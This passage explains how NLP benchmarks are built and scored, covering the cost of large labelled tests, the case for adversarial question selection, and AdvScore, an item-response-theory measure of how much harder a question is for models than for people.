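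Bowman and Dahl accept this diagnosis but would prefer larger tests with better labels, though these tests are expensive to build. An increase in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as one from 80% to 81%, a twentieth, but it is ten times smaller in absolute terms. They estimate that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. That estimate may be too high, because scores near 100% vary less by chance, and a simple sampling formula that accounts for this gives a factor of about twelve. Even so, they estimate that a test of 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

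Most of that money would buy labels for examples that every model gets right. Avoiding this waste by selecting difficult examples is the strongest practical argument for adversarial tests. But filtered MNLI was very hard and still distinguished poorly between models, because so many of the remaining examples were disputed or too hard for every model. The exam for experts separates models better, with scores from 20% to 40% before correction. Adversarial tests therefore seem worth using when people have checked the labels thoroughly and none of the models being ranked was the adversary. Running an ordinary test as well would show whether a model has lost one of the easier skills.

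### Scoring the gap between people and models

Checking labels doesn't show whether an example is hard for models in particular or just hard. Sung and colleagues therefore proposed AdvScore, which counts a question as adversarial when skilled people are likely to get it right and skilled models are likely to get it wrong. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that someone of skill θ answers a question correctly is

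P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers.

Suppose skilled people have ability θ = 1, skilled models have θ = −0.5, and a question has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0. The people have an 82% chance of answering correctly and the models 32%, a gap of 50 points. If the difficulty is instead b = 4, both chances are about 1% or less and the gap almost disappears. A mislabelled question behaves similarly, because people who know the right answer are also marked wrong. A test set built by keeping whatever models get wrong would include both the very hard question and the mislabelled one.

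AdvScore also accounts for how informative a question is. In this model, information is a²P(1 − P), which is highest for test-takers with an even chance of answering correctly. A question that almost everyone gets right or almost everyone gets wrong provides little information about anyone's skill.

Sung and colleagues compared several adversarial datasets this way. Their own, AdvQA, scored highest at 0.31. Bamboogle, a 2022 set of two-step questions that Google's search engine had answered wrongly, was easier for models than for people. Its questions were chosen to defeat a system that newer models outperform, so it no longer works as an adversarial test. The method reveals this ageing, which a model's accuracy alone would not.

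AdvQA's first place on AdvScore is unsurprising, since the same researchers designed the questions and the score. More importantly, AdvScore needs answers from people as well as models, so Sung and colleagues could compare only datasets with human answers. Applying it to an exam covering more than a hundred subjects would require several specialists to answer each part, and the five-minute limit on reviews suggests that their time is scarce.
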